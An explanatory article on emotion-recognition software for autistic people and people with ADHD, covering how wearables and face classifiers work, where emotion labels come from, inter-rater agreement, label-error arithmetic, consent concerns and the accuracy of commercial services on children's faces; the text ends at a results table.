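# Emotion-recognition AI for autistic people and people with ADHD: accuracy, consent and automated intervention

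## What emotion-recognition tools do for autistic people and people with ADHD

Emotion-recognition software infers a person's emotion from their face, voice, movement or body signals such as heart rate. It is part of affective computing, the field of computer science that deals with systems that detect and respond to human emotion. For more than twenty years, researchers have built such tools for autistic people and, much less often, for people with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). A tool might alert its wearer that a friend looks confused, suggest a breathing exercise when the wearer's pulse rises, or warn a teacher that a pupil may be about to lash out. People disagree about how often these inferences are right and who should be able to act on them.

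### Autism and ADHD

Autism is a lifelong condition that affects how a person communicates and relates to others. Autistic people also tend to have intense, focused interests and to repeat certain movements or routines. ADHD is a condition of persistent inattention, hyperactivity and impulsivity. Some people have both. *Using Wearable Technology to Predict the Occurrence of Severe Behavior Problems* (Romani, D’Mello and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that 8.5% of people in the United States have ADHD and 2.9% are autistic.

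Autistic people vary widely, as do people with ADHD. One autistic adult may speak fluently and hold down a job, while another may not speak and may need constant care. A child with ADHD may be unable to sit still, whereas adults with ADHD often feel restless in ways nobody else can see (Olinic, Stretea and Cherecheș, *Wearables in ADHD*, 2025).

What an autistic person feels can differ from what other people notice. The evidence on facial expressions is mixed. *Labeling images with facial emotion and the potential for pediatric healthcare* describes one experiment in which observers, including autistic observers, had more trouble identifying autistic people's expressions, and another in which 38 observers identified them more accurately. Bodily arousal (activation such as a faster heartbeat or sweating, which accompanies both pleasant and unpleasant states) can also differ from outward behaviour.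 *Physiological and communicative emotional disconcordance in children on the autism spectrum* cites a study of autistic adolescents in which their own reports of anxiety correlated with their arousal, but their parents' reports did not. The adolescents seem to have known better than their parents what they were feeling.

Some people have difficulty identifying and describing their own emotions, which is called alexithymia. It is more common among autistic people but is not part of autism, so careful studies try to separate the two. *The Conceptualization, Experience, and Recognition of Emotion in Autism* (Keating, Kraaijkamp and Cook, 2026), for instance, controlled for alexithymia when comparing 58 autistic and 59 non-autistic people. People with alexithymia may benefit most from software that names an emotion, but they may also be the least able to tell when the software is wrong.

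Camouflaging and stimming can make autistic people harder to interpret from outside. Camouflaging, also called masking, means hiding autistic traits or imitating non-autistic behaviour to fit in. Stimming is repetitive movement or sound, such as rocking or humming, that can help a person regulate their own state. In *Neurodiversity-Aware Multimodal Affective Computing for Neurodevelopmental Assessment*, Pomianek and Łęźniak-Seruga (2026) argue that software should not treat unusual behaviour in itself as a sign of trouble. Rocking may be keeping a person calm, and someone who looks ordinary may be working hard to appear that way. They recommend also comparing each person's signals with a personal baseline, meaning that person's usual range. This is a design proposal, and they say nobody has yet shown that such systems are generally better.

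People with ADHD often experience irritability and frustration alongside the better-known symptoms, according to Olinic and colleagues. The meta-analysis *Emotion processing difficulties in ADHD* describes difficulties with regulating, processing and recognising emotion, but the mechanisms remain unclear, and the changes in heart regulation that accompany poor emotional control also appear in other conditions. In *An assessment of dynamic facial emotion recognition and theory of mind*, Bozkurt, Yıldırım Demirdöğen and colleagues (2024) found that 47 children with ADHD recognised disgust and anger in faces less accurately than 38 children without it. Fidgeting and stimulant medication can both affect what a wearable sensor records, which gives emotion-recognition software more sources of error.

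### From a heartbeat to a stored record

Suppose an eleven-year-old autistic girl is doing her homework while wearing a smartwatch that her parents bought to detect distress early. The watch measures her pulse by shining light into her skin, and a motion sensor measures the movement of her wrist. These raw measurements are the signal. Software reduces the signal to features, such as her average heart rate over the past minute, the variation in time between beats, and the amount of movement. With a camera, the features might be the positions of the eyebrows and the corners of the mouth.

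The numbers are meaningful only when compared with examples, so before selling the watch, its developers collected recordings from other children and labelled each stretch "calm" or "distressed". A program called a classifier learns from these examples which patterns of features go with which label. *Automatic Emotion Recognition in Children with Autism* (Landowska, Karpus and colleagues, 2022), a review of the technical literature, found that researchers mostly choose labels from six basic emotions (joy, anger, fear, disgust, sadness and surprise) or rate each moment on two scales, from negative to positive and from passive to active.

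At the table, the girl's heart rate has risen from 85 to 118 beats per minute, and the classifier turns the latest minute of data into a distress score of 0.72. The company has set a threshold, say 0.60, and because the score exceeds it, the watch gives the reading "distress likely". This reading triggers the watch to buzz and show a breathing exercise, which counts as an automated intervention because no person decided on it first. The app then records the time, score and reading, and her father can open the record on his phone that evening.

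But perhaps she had just run upstairs, and the reading is a false alarm. El Kaliouby, Picard and Baron-Cohen noted in *Affective Computing and Autism* (2006) that heart rate climbs with exertion, or even a sneeze, as well as with anger. A threshold of 0.80 would have prevented the false alarm, but it would also miss more cases when she really is upset. The girl knows she was only out of breath, but her father sees a report in the app that she was distressed at 4:42.

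### Three arrangements

The girl's watch estimates her emotions and shows her the result, with a parent looking on. Other tools assess someone else's emotions or send the result to someone else, which changes the risks.

**Reading other people for the user.** Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tried a wearable camera with software that interpreted the face of whoever the wearer was talking to. El Kaliouby and colleagues describe a practical problem that soon arose, which was that an autistic wearer might not look at the other person's face, so the camera would film the floor or a shirt pocket. Later teams have put the hardware in smart glasses, including the Google Glass headsets that autistic children wore in *Toward Continuous Social Phenotyping*. The other person may never have agreed to be observed. El Kaliouby and colleagues also worried that conversation partners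 who knew about the device would expect the wearer to respond to every cue in real time, which would add to the social pressure the tool was meant to ease.

In *Emotional Self-Regulation of Individuals with Autism Spectrum Disorders*, Torrado, Gomez and Montoro (2017) tried out a smartwatch with two autistic people. The watch inferred outbursts from body signals and movement, then offered strategies for calming down. The wearer both supplies the data and receives the result, and can compare it with what they feel, ignore it or take the watch off. A wearer with alexithymia may have little to compare it with, though. Caregivers or relatives also wrote the calming strategies on a phone, so another person's idea of what calm should look like could still influence what the watch offered.

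**Reading the user for someone else.** Romani and colleagues give the example of a person who has learned that aggression brings attention. A wearable sensor alerts the caregiver that an outburst is likely in the next five to ten seconds, and the caregiver prompts the person to ask for attention in another way, or gives it immediately. *Prediction of Challenging Behaviors Associated with Profound Autism in a Classroom Setting* (2026) applies similar agitation sensing in school. These readings go to someone with power over the wearer, such as a parent, therapist or teacher, or in other settings an employer. A wrong reading can lead that person to interrupt or restrain someone who was fine, and even a correct one exposes a feeling the wearer may have wanted to keep private. Many wearers cannot give legal consent, so they can only be asked for their assent, meaning agreement that they are able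 to refuse. The European Union's AI Act largely bans emotion recognition in schools and workplaces, so using these tools there also raises a legal question.

The same wristband can serve its wearer one week and a school the next if the app's sharing settings change. The ethics of using it depend on who receives the reading, what they can do with it, and whether the person being observed can refuse.

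### How affective computing and autism research grew up together

Rosalind Picard, an engineer at MIT, launched affective computing in the 1990s, and autism soon became one of its main applications. By 2002 she and a colleague had built a teaching game with four stuffed dwarfs, one each for happy, angry, sad and surprised. A child watched a short video and picked up the matching dwarf, which the system recognised by its infrared signal.

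The 2006 paper explained the reasoning behind the partnership. Picard wrote it with Rana el Kaliouby, whose doctoral thesis was on software that infers mental states from faces, and the Cambridge psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen. They argued that neither computers nor most autistic people naturally pick up tone of voice or facial expression. (The description of *Autism Theory and Technology* (2006), an MIT course that Picard and el Kaliouby helped to teach, opens with nearly the same comparison.) Baron-Cohen's theory held that autistic people are often very good at analysing systems that follow rules. If engineers could turn social cues into something closer to such a system, both machines and autistic people might learn from it, and autistic people who had already worked out rules for social life could teach the engineers.

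The paper says that the aim is not to "fix" people, although the comparison implies that autistic people lack something. It also says that anyone who uses such tools should consent, or have a parent consent if they are a young child. It describes the task as hard, because no code-book links outward cues to inner states. A panel of 18 people who sorted videos of faces into six categories of mental state got only 54% right.

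Privacy concerns also influenced the hardware's design. Alea Teeters, in the same laboratory, built Self-Cam, a small camera worn on the chest that points up at the wearer's own face. It filmed only people who had agreed to be filmed, and it always had a face in view. The group planned a study with a Rhode Island school for autistic students in which student and teacher would each wear one, so that neither felt singled out.

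The other line of work measured body signals. A 2008 MIT project by Picard, Goodwin and colleagues, *Development of a new toolkit enabling wearable wireless autonomic nervous system communication*, aimed to build cheap, comfortable sensors that autistic people could wear through the day. Picard also co-founded Affectiva, which sells technology for measuring emotion. Such sensors have since become ordinary consumer goods, and the devices used in the studies in Romani and colleagues' review include a Xiaomi fitness bracelet and a Garmin watch. Research prototypes have also become more elaborate. *Realtime Multimodal Emotion Estimation using Behavioral and Neurophysiological Data* (Herbuela, 2025) describes a system that combines brain activity, heart signals, skin conductance, face and speech in one live display for neurodivergent users (people whose minds work differently from the majority's).

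Researchers have not always followed the early principle that people should be able to take off a wearable device at will. A 2006 paper compared affective wearables to spectacles or a hearing aid for this reason. Twenty years later, Romani and colleagues describe how some research teams dropped participants who might not tolerate a sensor. One team, working with children of about three, deliberately put the device where the child could not easily reach it.

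### What users and families hope to gain

For people who find others hard to read, the appeal of emotion-recognition tools is relief from constant effort. El Kaliouby and colleagues quote an autistic person who lay awake replaying conversations to work out what went wrong, and who said social interactions "all seem like a strategy game". A prompt at the right moment might spare them some of that work.

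Other people want to know earlier when they are stressed. Torrado and colleagues chose a smartwatch partly because plenty of people wear one, so it carries no stigma. Olinic and colleagues report that people with ADHD have mostly tolerated wearables well and liked having objective feedback, though the studies behind that finding are small and short.

Families who live with severe aggression or self-injury have a more urgent reason to want these tools. Behavioural treatment often works, but Romani and colleagues cite research in which problem behaviour returned in 19 of 25 applications after the treatment changed. Each relapse can injure the person or the caregiver, and even a few seconds' warning could help. Parents of a child who holds in distress all day at school might want a sign that the child is struggling before the distress comes out as anger or withdrawal.

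These hopes come from developers as much as from users. *A scoping review of inclusive and adaptive human–AI interaction design* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covered 117 papers on AI for neurodivergent people. Only about 23% of the papers directly involved neurodivergent people in working out what a system should do. In one study that did, on chatbot support for autistic people, participants wanted nonjudgmental help, autonomy and control over their privacy.

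### How much research there is

The autism literature is large, but many of its studies are small. Landowska and colleagues screened hundreds of papers and found only 17 studies that had tested emotion recognition on autistic children. Most of those involved between one and seven children, and where researchers reported sex, 18% of the participants were girls. The 13 studies of wearables and severe behaviour in Romani and colleagues' review included 188 people in total. Robots for children have been studied more. *Affective Computing Approaches in Child–Robot Interaction* (Cano, Vásconez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 105 studies and found a strong emphasis on autism, although its search terms named autism, which will have skewed the count towards it.

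Much research covers digital tools for ADHD, but very little of it concerns software that infers emotion. *Digital health technologies for adults with ADHD* covers 133 studies, and the treatment tools in them mostly deliver cognitive therapy through a website or an app. Olinic and colleagues found 31 reports on wearables, but these cover ADHD monitoring and treatment in general, including movement, attention and sleep. *A Narrative Review to Identify Promising Approaches for Digital Health Interventions* reports "surprisingly little specific evidence" on digital tools that help adolescents with ADHD regulate emotion, and cites a survey of 109 ADHD apps, none of which had that purpose. *AI-Driven Interventions for Neurocognitive, Self-Regulation, and Adaptive Skill Development* reviews 24 randomised trials of AI-based interventions, in which the ADHD results concern attention and impulsivity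 and the autism results concern social communication.

Pomianek and Łęźniak-Seruga warn against using findings from autism to fill the gap in evidence on ADHD, and call for separate validation in each condition. Karabekiroglu, Usta and colleagues (2026) did some of the groundwork in *Computerized Analysis of Face Emotion Recognition Skills and Facial Behaviors in Children*, using software to analyse the expressions of 56 children with ADHD and 45 without. The study looked at how the children's faces moved but did not test whether software can tell what they feel.

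## Where emotion labels come from and how reliable they are

No instrument measures what people feel, so researchers test emotion-recognition software against emotion labels. A label is the emotion that somebody has assigned to a recording. Developers also use such labels to train the software, so if the labels are wrong, the software can learn the mistakes and still do well on the test.

Suppose a boy is furious about losing a board game but smiles because his grandmother is watching, and she thinks he is content. Someone labelling a video of the game could record the anger he feels, the smile he shows or the contentment she sees in him. Mohammad (2021), in *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis*, draws a similar distinction for software that analyses language, which may infer what a speaker feels, what listeners think the speaker feels, or what the speaker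 is trying to convey. Researchers commonly describe their systems as inferring what people feel, which Mohammad thinks is perhaps the most misused description. Mohammad argues that a machine can never infer someone's true emotional state, though it may pick up some small part of it well enough to be useful.

### Four sources of labels

A developer can pay strangers to watch recordings and choose an emotion for each one. Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024), in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, trained one of their networks on 247,292 clips of faces from YouTube, labelled by English speakers in India. The raters gave 342,546 ratings, or about 1.4 per clip, based on how the faces looked to them, without the people's own accounts of what they felt.

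Raters who see only a face also don't see the setting. *Context Reconsidered* reproduces a close-up of the tennis player Serena Williams in which her expression is easy to misread. The full photograph makes it obvious that she is triumphant, having just beaten her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open.

Other datasets use acted prompts. Someone asks a volunteer to look angry, and the recording is labelled "angry" whatever the volunteer feels. Such a label reflects what people believe an emotion looks like. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) found that posed faces fit the textbook patterns much better than spontaneous ones. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios and found that only fear, happiness and surprise, out of 13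 emotion categories, had a moderately reliable and distinctive face.

Self-report, or asking people what they feel, comes closest to felt emotion and is the measure scientists most often compare with facial movements. It works only if people notice the feeling, have a word for it and are willing to tell a researcher. Timing matters too, because someone who fills in a form after a ten-minute task has to summarize ten minutes of feelings in one answer.

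The last source of labels is the situation. A researcher shows someone a snake or gives them a mild electric shock, then labels the recording "fear". Barrett and colleagues point out that a shock might equally produce irritation or curiosity. Assuming that a situation produces a particular emotion is especially risky with autistic people, many of whom experience sound, light and touch unusually strongly or weakly. A researcher who labels every recording from a birthday party "happy" will mislabel a child who finds the noise unbearable.

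Body signals can't at present show which emotion label is right, according to Barrett and colleagues, who cite statistical summaries of hundreds of experiments. When people are angry, for example, their skin conductance (a measure of sweating) may go up, go down or stay the same. Researchers who look for a bodily signature of anger also have to decide who was angry, and they rely on self-report or their own assumptions to do so. Their accuracy figures therefore always measure agreement between one human judgement and another.

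### The dispute over facial expressions

Many developers assume that each basic emotion has its own facial expression, such as a scowl for anger or a pout for sadness. Barrett and colleagues call this the common view and set out the conditions it would have to meet. People would have to usually scowl when they are angry (reliability) and rarely scowl when they are not (specificity), and both would have to hold across situations and cultures.

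The best evidence available on reliability was a meta-analysis covering 76 studies and 4,487 people. During an emotional episode, people made the expected face about 22% of the time on average, ranging from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. The correlation between the strength of the expression and the strength of the emotion averaged 0.31, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. These results are better than chance, but a system that relied on scowls to detect anger would miss most of it.

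Specificity is harder to judge because most studies don't report how often an expression appears when the emotion is absent, but the available examples are discouraging. People also scowl when concentrating or confused. Researchers long took a smile that raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes as a sign of genuine happiness. In two field studies of judo fighters who had just won their matches, only 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 smiled this way. Whether a fighter was interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than how happy they said they were.

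Barrett and colleagues conclude that a scowl is one expression of anger among several, and that such expressions are not reliable or specific enough to justify inferring what someone feels, though they still think faces carry meaning. *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication*, which agrees with them, suggests that many apparent expressions of emotion are comments on what someone else is doing. For example, a person may make an "angry" face to condemn someone's behavior or a "happy" face to appease them.

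In a later experiment with video calls, *Emotional contagion in dyadic online video conferences*, speakers reported clearly different amounts of anger, joy and sadness in the three conditions. Measurements of their faces showed no significant difference in anger or sadness. They did show a difference in joy, but speakers in the anger condition looked about as joyful as those in the joy condition.

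Defenders of facial expression as a guide to emotion have two main answers to their critics. The older one is that each emotion does have a characteristic face, but people often hide or modify it, out of politeness for example. This may well be true, but a developer's software can analyse only the modified face. The newer answer is that scientists have been testing the wrong thing. *Mapping the Passions*, which appeared in the same journal issue as Barrett and colleagues' review, argues for replacing the six emotions and their fixed faces with a much more detailed account of what people feel and show.

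Cowen and colleagues tested this idea with about 1,400 people, mostly in North America, Europe and Japan. Participants watched short emotional videos in front of a webcam and chose from 34 emotions to describe their reactions, which produced 45,231 recordings. When the researchers averaged many viewers' facial expressions, they could predict the average feeling a video evoked with a correlation of 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan. They could distinguish at least 12 kinds of feeling this way, although sadness and anger counted as a single kind.

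This is strong evidence that faces carry information about emotion, but a watch or a classroom camera never gets to average many faces. It has one child at one moment. From a single recording, the correlations fell to 0.26 in the United States and 0.14 in Japan, and even these were correlations with what the average viewer felt. People's own faces did predict their own reports better than other people's faces did, but Cowen and colleagues could not say how accurately, because nobody knows how reliable each person's report was. The conditions were also favourable. The researchers had told participants to use their faces expressively, after people in a pilot said they had been holding back. (The lead author works at Hume AI, a company that sells emotion-recognition technology.)

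The two camps therefore disagree less about judging one person's emotion from their face than their papers' titles suggest. Cowen and colleagues write that their findings do not support treating facial movements as diagnostic of what someone feels. *Faking It Isn't Making It*, a review that cites researchers from both sides, describes general agreement that certain facial expressions accompany certain emotions more often than chance, but calls the relationship weak and variable. Reading many people's faces to find out which film scene makes audiences laugh is much more defensible than reading one pupil's face to decide whether they are angry.

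Cowen and colleagues also found that a model fitted to American faces was useless on Japanese ones, with a correlation of 0.01. After they adjusted for how intensely people in each country moved their faces, the correlation rose to 0.67. If autistic people differed from other people only in how much they moved their faces, a similar adjustment might help a lot.

However, the differences seem to go beyond intensity. In *Mismatching Expressions*, Keating, Sowden-Carvalho and colleagues (2026) used motion capture to record 4,896 expressions of anger, happiness and sadness by autistic and non-autistic adults. The two groups moved their faces differently even after the researchers controlled for face shape and alexithymia. For example, autistic participants raised their upper lip more to show sadness. Adjusting for intensity alone would not correct for such differences.

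### What observers and software made of autistic faces

In *Discrepancies between feeling and expressing*, Foster, Dunn and colleagues (2026) compared people's ratings of their own emotions with how observers and software interpreted recordings of them. They filmed 20 autistic and 20 non-autistic adults reliving events that had made them happy, sad or angry, some mildly and some strongly. The participants rated how intensely they felt the emotion while reliving each event. 379 non-autistic observers watched short, silent clips, named the emotion and rated its strength. Half of them did not know who was autistic. The researchers also ran the recordings through iMotions, a commercial package that classified each expression as positive, negative or neutral.

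The observers recognised happiness more accurately in the non-autistic participants, and sadness and anger more accurately in the autistic participants. They also thought the autistic participants expressed sadness and anger more intensely, although both groups reported feeling their emotions about equally strongly. Telling the observers who was autistic made little difference.

The human observers saw more sadness and anger in autistic faces, but the software more often classified autistic people's mild expressions as neutral and non-autistic people's as positive. A developer who used the observers as raters could therefore build a system that exaggerates autistic people's sadness and anger, while one who relied on the software could miss their milder feelings.

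The software did not necessarily classify the non-autistic participants' emotions correctly. Two of the three emotions were unpleasant, so "positive" was often the wrong answer, and some of those participants may have been smiling politely while recalling an irritating event. The number of autistic participants also matters more than the number of observers, and there were only 20, all of them adults who could recall an event on request and rate their feelings about it.

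In *Do you feel me?*, non-autistic participants tracked the changing intensity of emotions less accurately in autistic narrators than in non-autistic narrators, mainly in happy and sad stories. The result for happiness fits with Foster and colleagues' findings. The result for sadness differs from theirs, but the two don't necessarily conflict, because recognising that someone is sad is a different task from following how sad they are from one moment to the next.

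One might suspect that autistic people are hard to judge because their faces move less. Some studies support this, but *Is There a Link Between Autistic People Being Perceived Unfavorably* describes research in which observers misjudged what autistic people were reacting to, even though a separate group generally rated their expressions as no less intense. The faces were expressive, and people misread them. (Misreading between autistic and non-autistic people may run both ways, an idea known as the double empathy problem.)

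Evidence from posed faces is harder to apply, because it shows what expressions people can make on request, while a distress detector has to work on spontaneous ones. *Can Neurotypical Individuals Read Autistic Facial Expressions?* (Brewer, Biotti and colleagues, 2015) raised the possibility that some of the social difficulty usually attributed to autistic people comes from others failing to read them. *Non-Autistic Adults Can Recognize Posed Autistic Facial Expressions* (Lampi, Brewer and colleagues, 2023) reached the more encouraging conclusion in its title. Both can be right, depending on who poses and how.

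### Asking autistic people what they feel

Asking autistic people what they feel avoids relying on observers who may misjudge them, but alexithymia, or difficulty identifying and describing one's own emotions, makes self-reports less reliable. Estimates suggest that around half of autistic people have a high level of alexithymia. Someone with a high level may mistake anger for being too hot, or know only that they feel bad. If asked to choose between "angry", "anxious" and "sad", they may pick whichever word seems closest, and the dataset will record that answer in the same way as everyone else's.

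Keating and colleagues tested whether autism itself makes people's accounts of their feelings less reliable, using a task that did not require participants to put those feelings into words. Participants saw pairs of images known to evoke anger, happiness or sadness and rated how similar the two images made them feel. The more similar someone's ratings for an image that evokes anger and one that evokes sadness, the less well that person distinguishes the two emotions.

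A second task measured consistency. Participants repeatedly chose which of two images made them feel more of an emotion, such as anger. Their choices were inconsistent if they chose image A over B and B over C, but C over A. A person who answered this way would be a poor source of labels, because they might label the same event differently on another day.

After controlling for alexithymia, Keating and colleagues found no difference between autistic and non-autistic adults in either consistency or differentiation. The evidence was stronger for consistency, where the results were about five times as likely if the groups were the same as if they differed. For telling apart distinct emotions such as anger and sadness, the ratio was only 1.2 to 1, which is almost no evidence either way. An earlier study found that autistic adolescents differentiated their emotions less well. That study had only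 18 autistic participants and did not control for alexithymia, but the participants were about half the age of Keating and colleagues' adults, so the difference may be real in teenagers.

There is no good reason to dismiss an adult's account of their feelings because they are autistic. Whether that account or a system's reading should prevail when they conflict is partly a question of authority. Although a statistician can adjust for alexithymia (difficulty identifying one's own feelings) when comparing groups, a developer can't remove it from customers. In Keating and colleagues' study, autistic participants averaged about 62 for alexithymia on a scale from 20 to 100, and non-autistic participants averaged about 49. The scale is itself a questionnaire, so people who have trouble knowing what they feel must report how much trouble they have.

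Developers could measure alexithymia when they collect self-reports and check whether the software is less accurate for people who score highly. They could also let people answer "I don't know" and keep those answers. Discarding these answers would make the data tidier but exclude many of the people who most want help naming their emotions.

The choice of available labels can also cause problems. Zolyomi and Snyder (2021), in *Social-Emotional-Sensory Design Map for Affective Computing Informed by Neurodivergent Experiences*, interviewed 18 autistic young adults and showed them pictures of emotions that therapists and engineers commonly use. They concluded that the pictures relied too much on standard categories and left out the context of a feeling. One participant, Jack, described a burst of anger as releasing the energy of every punch he had taken over the years, and another, Sarah, described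 taking in an intense world that she couldn't block out. "Angry" might be a fair label for Jack's experience, but it is unclear which of the six basic emotions would fit Sarah's.

### People who speak little or not at all

Someone who does not speak may still be able to report a feeling by typing, pointing at pictures or using a device that speaks for them. Pictures have the same problem that Zolyomi and Snyder found. Keating and colleagues' participants compared how two images made them feel, which is a promising method to adapt because it needs no emotion words. But those participants also filled in long questionnaires and typed definitions of 20 emotions, so the study cannot show that the method works for people with little language.

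For many people with high support needs, the labels come from a parent, a teacher or a trained observer. *Caregiver-observer agreement of emotion expressivity in autistic and typically developing young children* (2024), a master's thesis, notes that caregivers are a cheap and quick source of information, while trained observers may be more objective but see a child only in a specific context. For example, a mother may know that her son hums in a certain way before he gets upset, but an observer who watches him for half an hour probably doesn't.

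Caring for a nonspeaking child does not seem to make someone better at reading faces in general. In *Mothers of Nonspeaking Autistic Children Detect Happiness and Sadness from Facial Expressions*, Lampi and Jaswal (2021) tested whether these mothers become more sensitive to subtle expressions. Mothers needed less information than non-mothers to detect happiness, but it made no difference whether their own child was autistic. Any advantage probably comes from knowing one child's habits and history, which a stranger labelling a video does not know. Parents can also misjudge their own children, as the research on autistic adolescents' anxiety suggested.

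Some developers avoid the problem by labelling behaviour instead of emotion. Two observers can agree fairly easily on whether a boy hit someone at 10:15. A classifier trained on such labels predicts hitting, which may be what a school wants to know. It should not be sold as a distress detector, because a boy who is in pain but sits still would go into the training data as calm.

### The missing evidence on ADHD

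None of these experiments set out to test emotion labels in people with ADHD. Bozkurt and colleagues studied how children with ADHD recognise other people's emotions, so their findings would be relevant if those children labelled others' emotions, but not if they labelled their own.

Emotion labels may have particular problems for people with ADHD. If frustration flares up and passes within a minute, a single label for a whole lesson will miss it. Raters might also mistake ordinary fidgeting for agitation. To measure these errors, researchers would need to ask people with ADHD what they feel at the time, preferably both on and off medication, and compare their answers with what raters see.

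### Agreement between raters

When two raters label the same recordings, researchers can at least check whether they agree, but the percentage of matching labels can be very misleading. For example, two people might watch 100 clips of a child and each label 10 "distressed" and 90 "calm". If they agree on 84 calm clips and 4 distressed ones, they agree 88% of the time. But if they had assigned the same numbers of labels at random, they would still be expected to agree on 82 clips, because most of the labels are "calm".

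Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this. It takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most there could have been:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the example, chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, so 0.33 is poor, even though the raters agreed on 88% of the clips. Kappa is low because they agreed on only 4 of the 16 clips that at least one of them called distressed.

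People agree much more easily on what a face does than on what it means. In the Facial Action Coding System, coders train for weeks to record individual movements, such as a raised inner eyebrow, without interpreting them as emotions. Barrett and colleagues report that experts approach a reliability of 0.80 for individual movements. If a company quotes a figure like this, it matters whether its raters were labelling movements or emotions.

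Raters can also agree on a wrong label. Ten raters who see only the close-up of Serena Williams could all choose the same wrong emotion and still have an excellent kappa. Disagreement can be useful information, but developers often discard it by taking a majority vote. If four non-autistic raters call a face blank and one autistic rater calls it content, the final label will be "blank". Mohammad lists this merging of labels among the ethical choices in building a system, and warns that software which recognises only some ways of expressing emotion implies that the others aren't normal.

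### How label errors add up

Suppose a classifier has to tell "distressed" from "calm". The labels match what people felt 70% of the time, and the classifier matches the labels 80% of the time. The developer will naturally advertise the 80%, but the classifier could match what people felt anywhere from 50% to 90% of the time, depending on whether it disagrees with the labels when they are right or when they are wrong. If its disagreements are unrelated to the labels' errors, it matches what people felt 62% of the time.

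Suppose there are two emotions to choose from, 70% of the labels are right, and a classifier matches 80% of the labels, whether they are right or wrong. The classifier identifies the true emotion when it matches a right label, which happens in 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of cases, or when it differs from a wrong one, which happens in 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% of cases. It is therefore right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Even a classifier that matched every label would be right only 70% of the time. With six emotions, the total would usually be lower than 62%, because a classifier that differs from a wrong label will often choose another wrong emotion.

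This calculation assumes that the classifier's errors are independent of the labels' errors, which may be too generous. A classifier learns from raters' labels, so if raters regularly mistake an autistic child's concentration for anger, it will probably do the same. The developer would see 80% agreement with the labels whether the classifier matched felt emotion 50% of the time or 90%. It would match only 50% of the time if all its disagreements were with correct labels, and 90% if every disagreement corrected a wrong label.

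Testing a classifier against labels can also hide a difference between groups. If the classifier matched the labels 80% of the time for both groups, but the labels matched felt emotion 80% of the time for non-autistic people and only 60% for autistic people (these figures are invented), the same arithmetic would give an accuracy for felt emotion of about 68% for non-autistic people and 56% for autistic people.

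## How well face-reading software works on autistic people and people with ADHD

The imaginary classifier above matched its labels 80% of the time. In a 2020 test of commercial services on autistic children's faces, the best service matched about 60% of the labels. That test is old and had several flaws, but newer studies of children's faces help explain the result.

### How a face classifier learns

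The software first finds the face in a picture and crops the image around it. A neural network called the backbone then turns the pixels into a long list of numbers that capture features such as the shape of the mouth. Engineers often train the backbone on huge collections of faces for another purpose, such as recognising who someone is. A much smaller component, the head, uses these numbers to pick an emotion. It learns the boundaries between emotions from labelled pictures. If nearly every gaping mouth in those pictures is labelled "surprise", the head will treat a gaping mouth as surprise.

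A classifier can fail on faces that differ from its training pictures, and most of those pictures show adults. Children's faces differ from adults' in their proportions, fat and wrinkles. *Hugging Rain Man* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the collections that do cover children consist mostly of posed expressions, and it identifies only two open collections that include autistic people. One holds 2,926 pictures gathered from the internet by keyword search, with no expert record of who was autistic. The other covers 57 autistic people but contains software measurements of their faces instead of the videos.

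Researchers have usually worked with very few autistic participants. *Computer vision in autism spectrum disorder research* (De Belen, Bednarz and colleagues, 2020) lists 25 studies of facial expression from 2009 to 2019. Fourteen had ten or fewer autistic participants, and only two had more than 25.

The mismatch between adults and children is easier to study because there are more pictures. In *Whose Face Is It Anyway?*, Hallmen, Kampa and André (2026) tested five freely available models on pictures of children. They did not look at autism. The models had been trained on AffectNet, a large set of mainly adult photographs. Their accuracy was 66% to 96% on studio portraits of children posing, but 49% to 64% on CAFE, a set of 1,192 more varied pictures of children aged two to eight. This fits with *Improved Digital Therapy for Developmental Pediatrics Using Domain-Specific Artificial Intelligence*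 (2022), which gives 56% as the best earlier result on CAFE for software not trained on it.

The best models did nearly as well on CAFE as untrained adults, who average 66%. The models also scored only 44% to 68% on AffectNet's own test pictures, which suggests that the difficulty of the pictures matters at least as much as the age of the faces. *Reduced task adaptation and contextual awareness in autistic adults* (2026) found that, in a controlled test, the commercial program FaceReader recognised emotions about as accurately as non-autistic adults did.

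The five models did much worse on spontaneous video. In one set of clips, they were right 30% to 42% of the time, while always answering "happy" would have been right 34% of the time. The children in these clips moved and talked, and most frames showed no clear expression. A homework app or a classroom camera would have to work with footage like this.

On CAFE, the models correctly identified the emotion in 69% of closed-mouth faces but 46% of open-mouth ones. When they got an open-mouth face wrong, they usually labelled it "surprise". Part of the gap arose because the two groups of pictures contained different emotions, but 10 to 21 percentage points remained after Hallmen and colleagues adjusted for this. The software could therefore label a child who talks or hums a lot as surprised for much of the day.

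### Four commercial services in 2020

In *The Performance of Emotion Classifiers for Children With Parent-Reported Autism*, Kalantarian, Jedoui and colleagues (2020) tested services that any app developer could pay to use, from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and a smaller company, Sighthound. The pictures came from *Guess What?*, a charades game for phones that the team had made. A parent holds the phone against their forehead with the screen facing the child, who acts out the emoji or face shown while the parent guesses. The phone films the child for 90 seconds.

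The team used 46 videos of 21 autistic children, 18 of them boys, with an average age of about seven. They took two frames from each second, and two people labelled each frame. The labels record how a child looked, usually while pretending, so the test could not show whether a service identified what the child felt.

The table gives the number of frames that each service labelled correctly.

| Label | Frames | Amazon | Microsoft | Google | Sighthound |
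|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1,393 | 679 | 744 | no such label | 902 |
| Happy | 864 | 709 | 695 | 676 | 545 |
| Surprised | 165 | 94 | 80 | 93 | 90 |
| Disgusted | 69 | 4 | 0 | no such label | 10 |
| Sad | 60 | 19 | 20 | 10 | 13 |
| Angry | 51 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |

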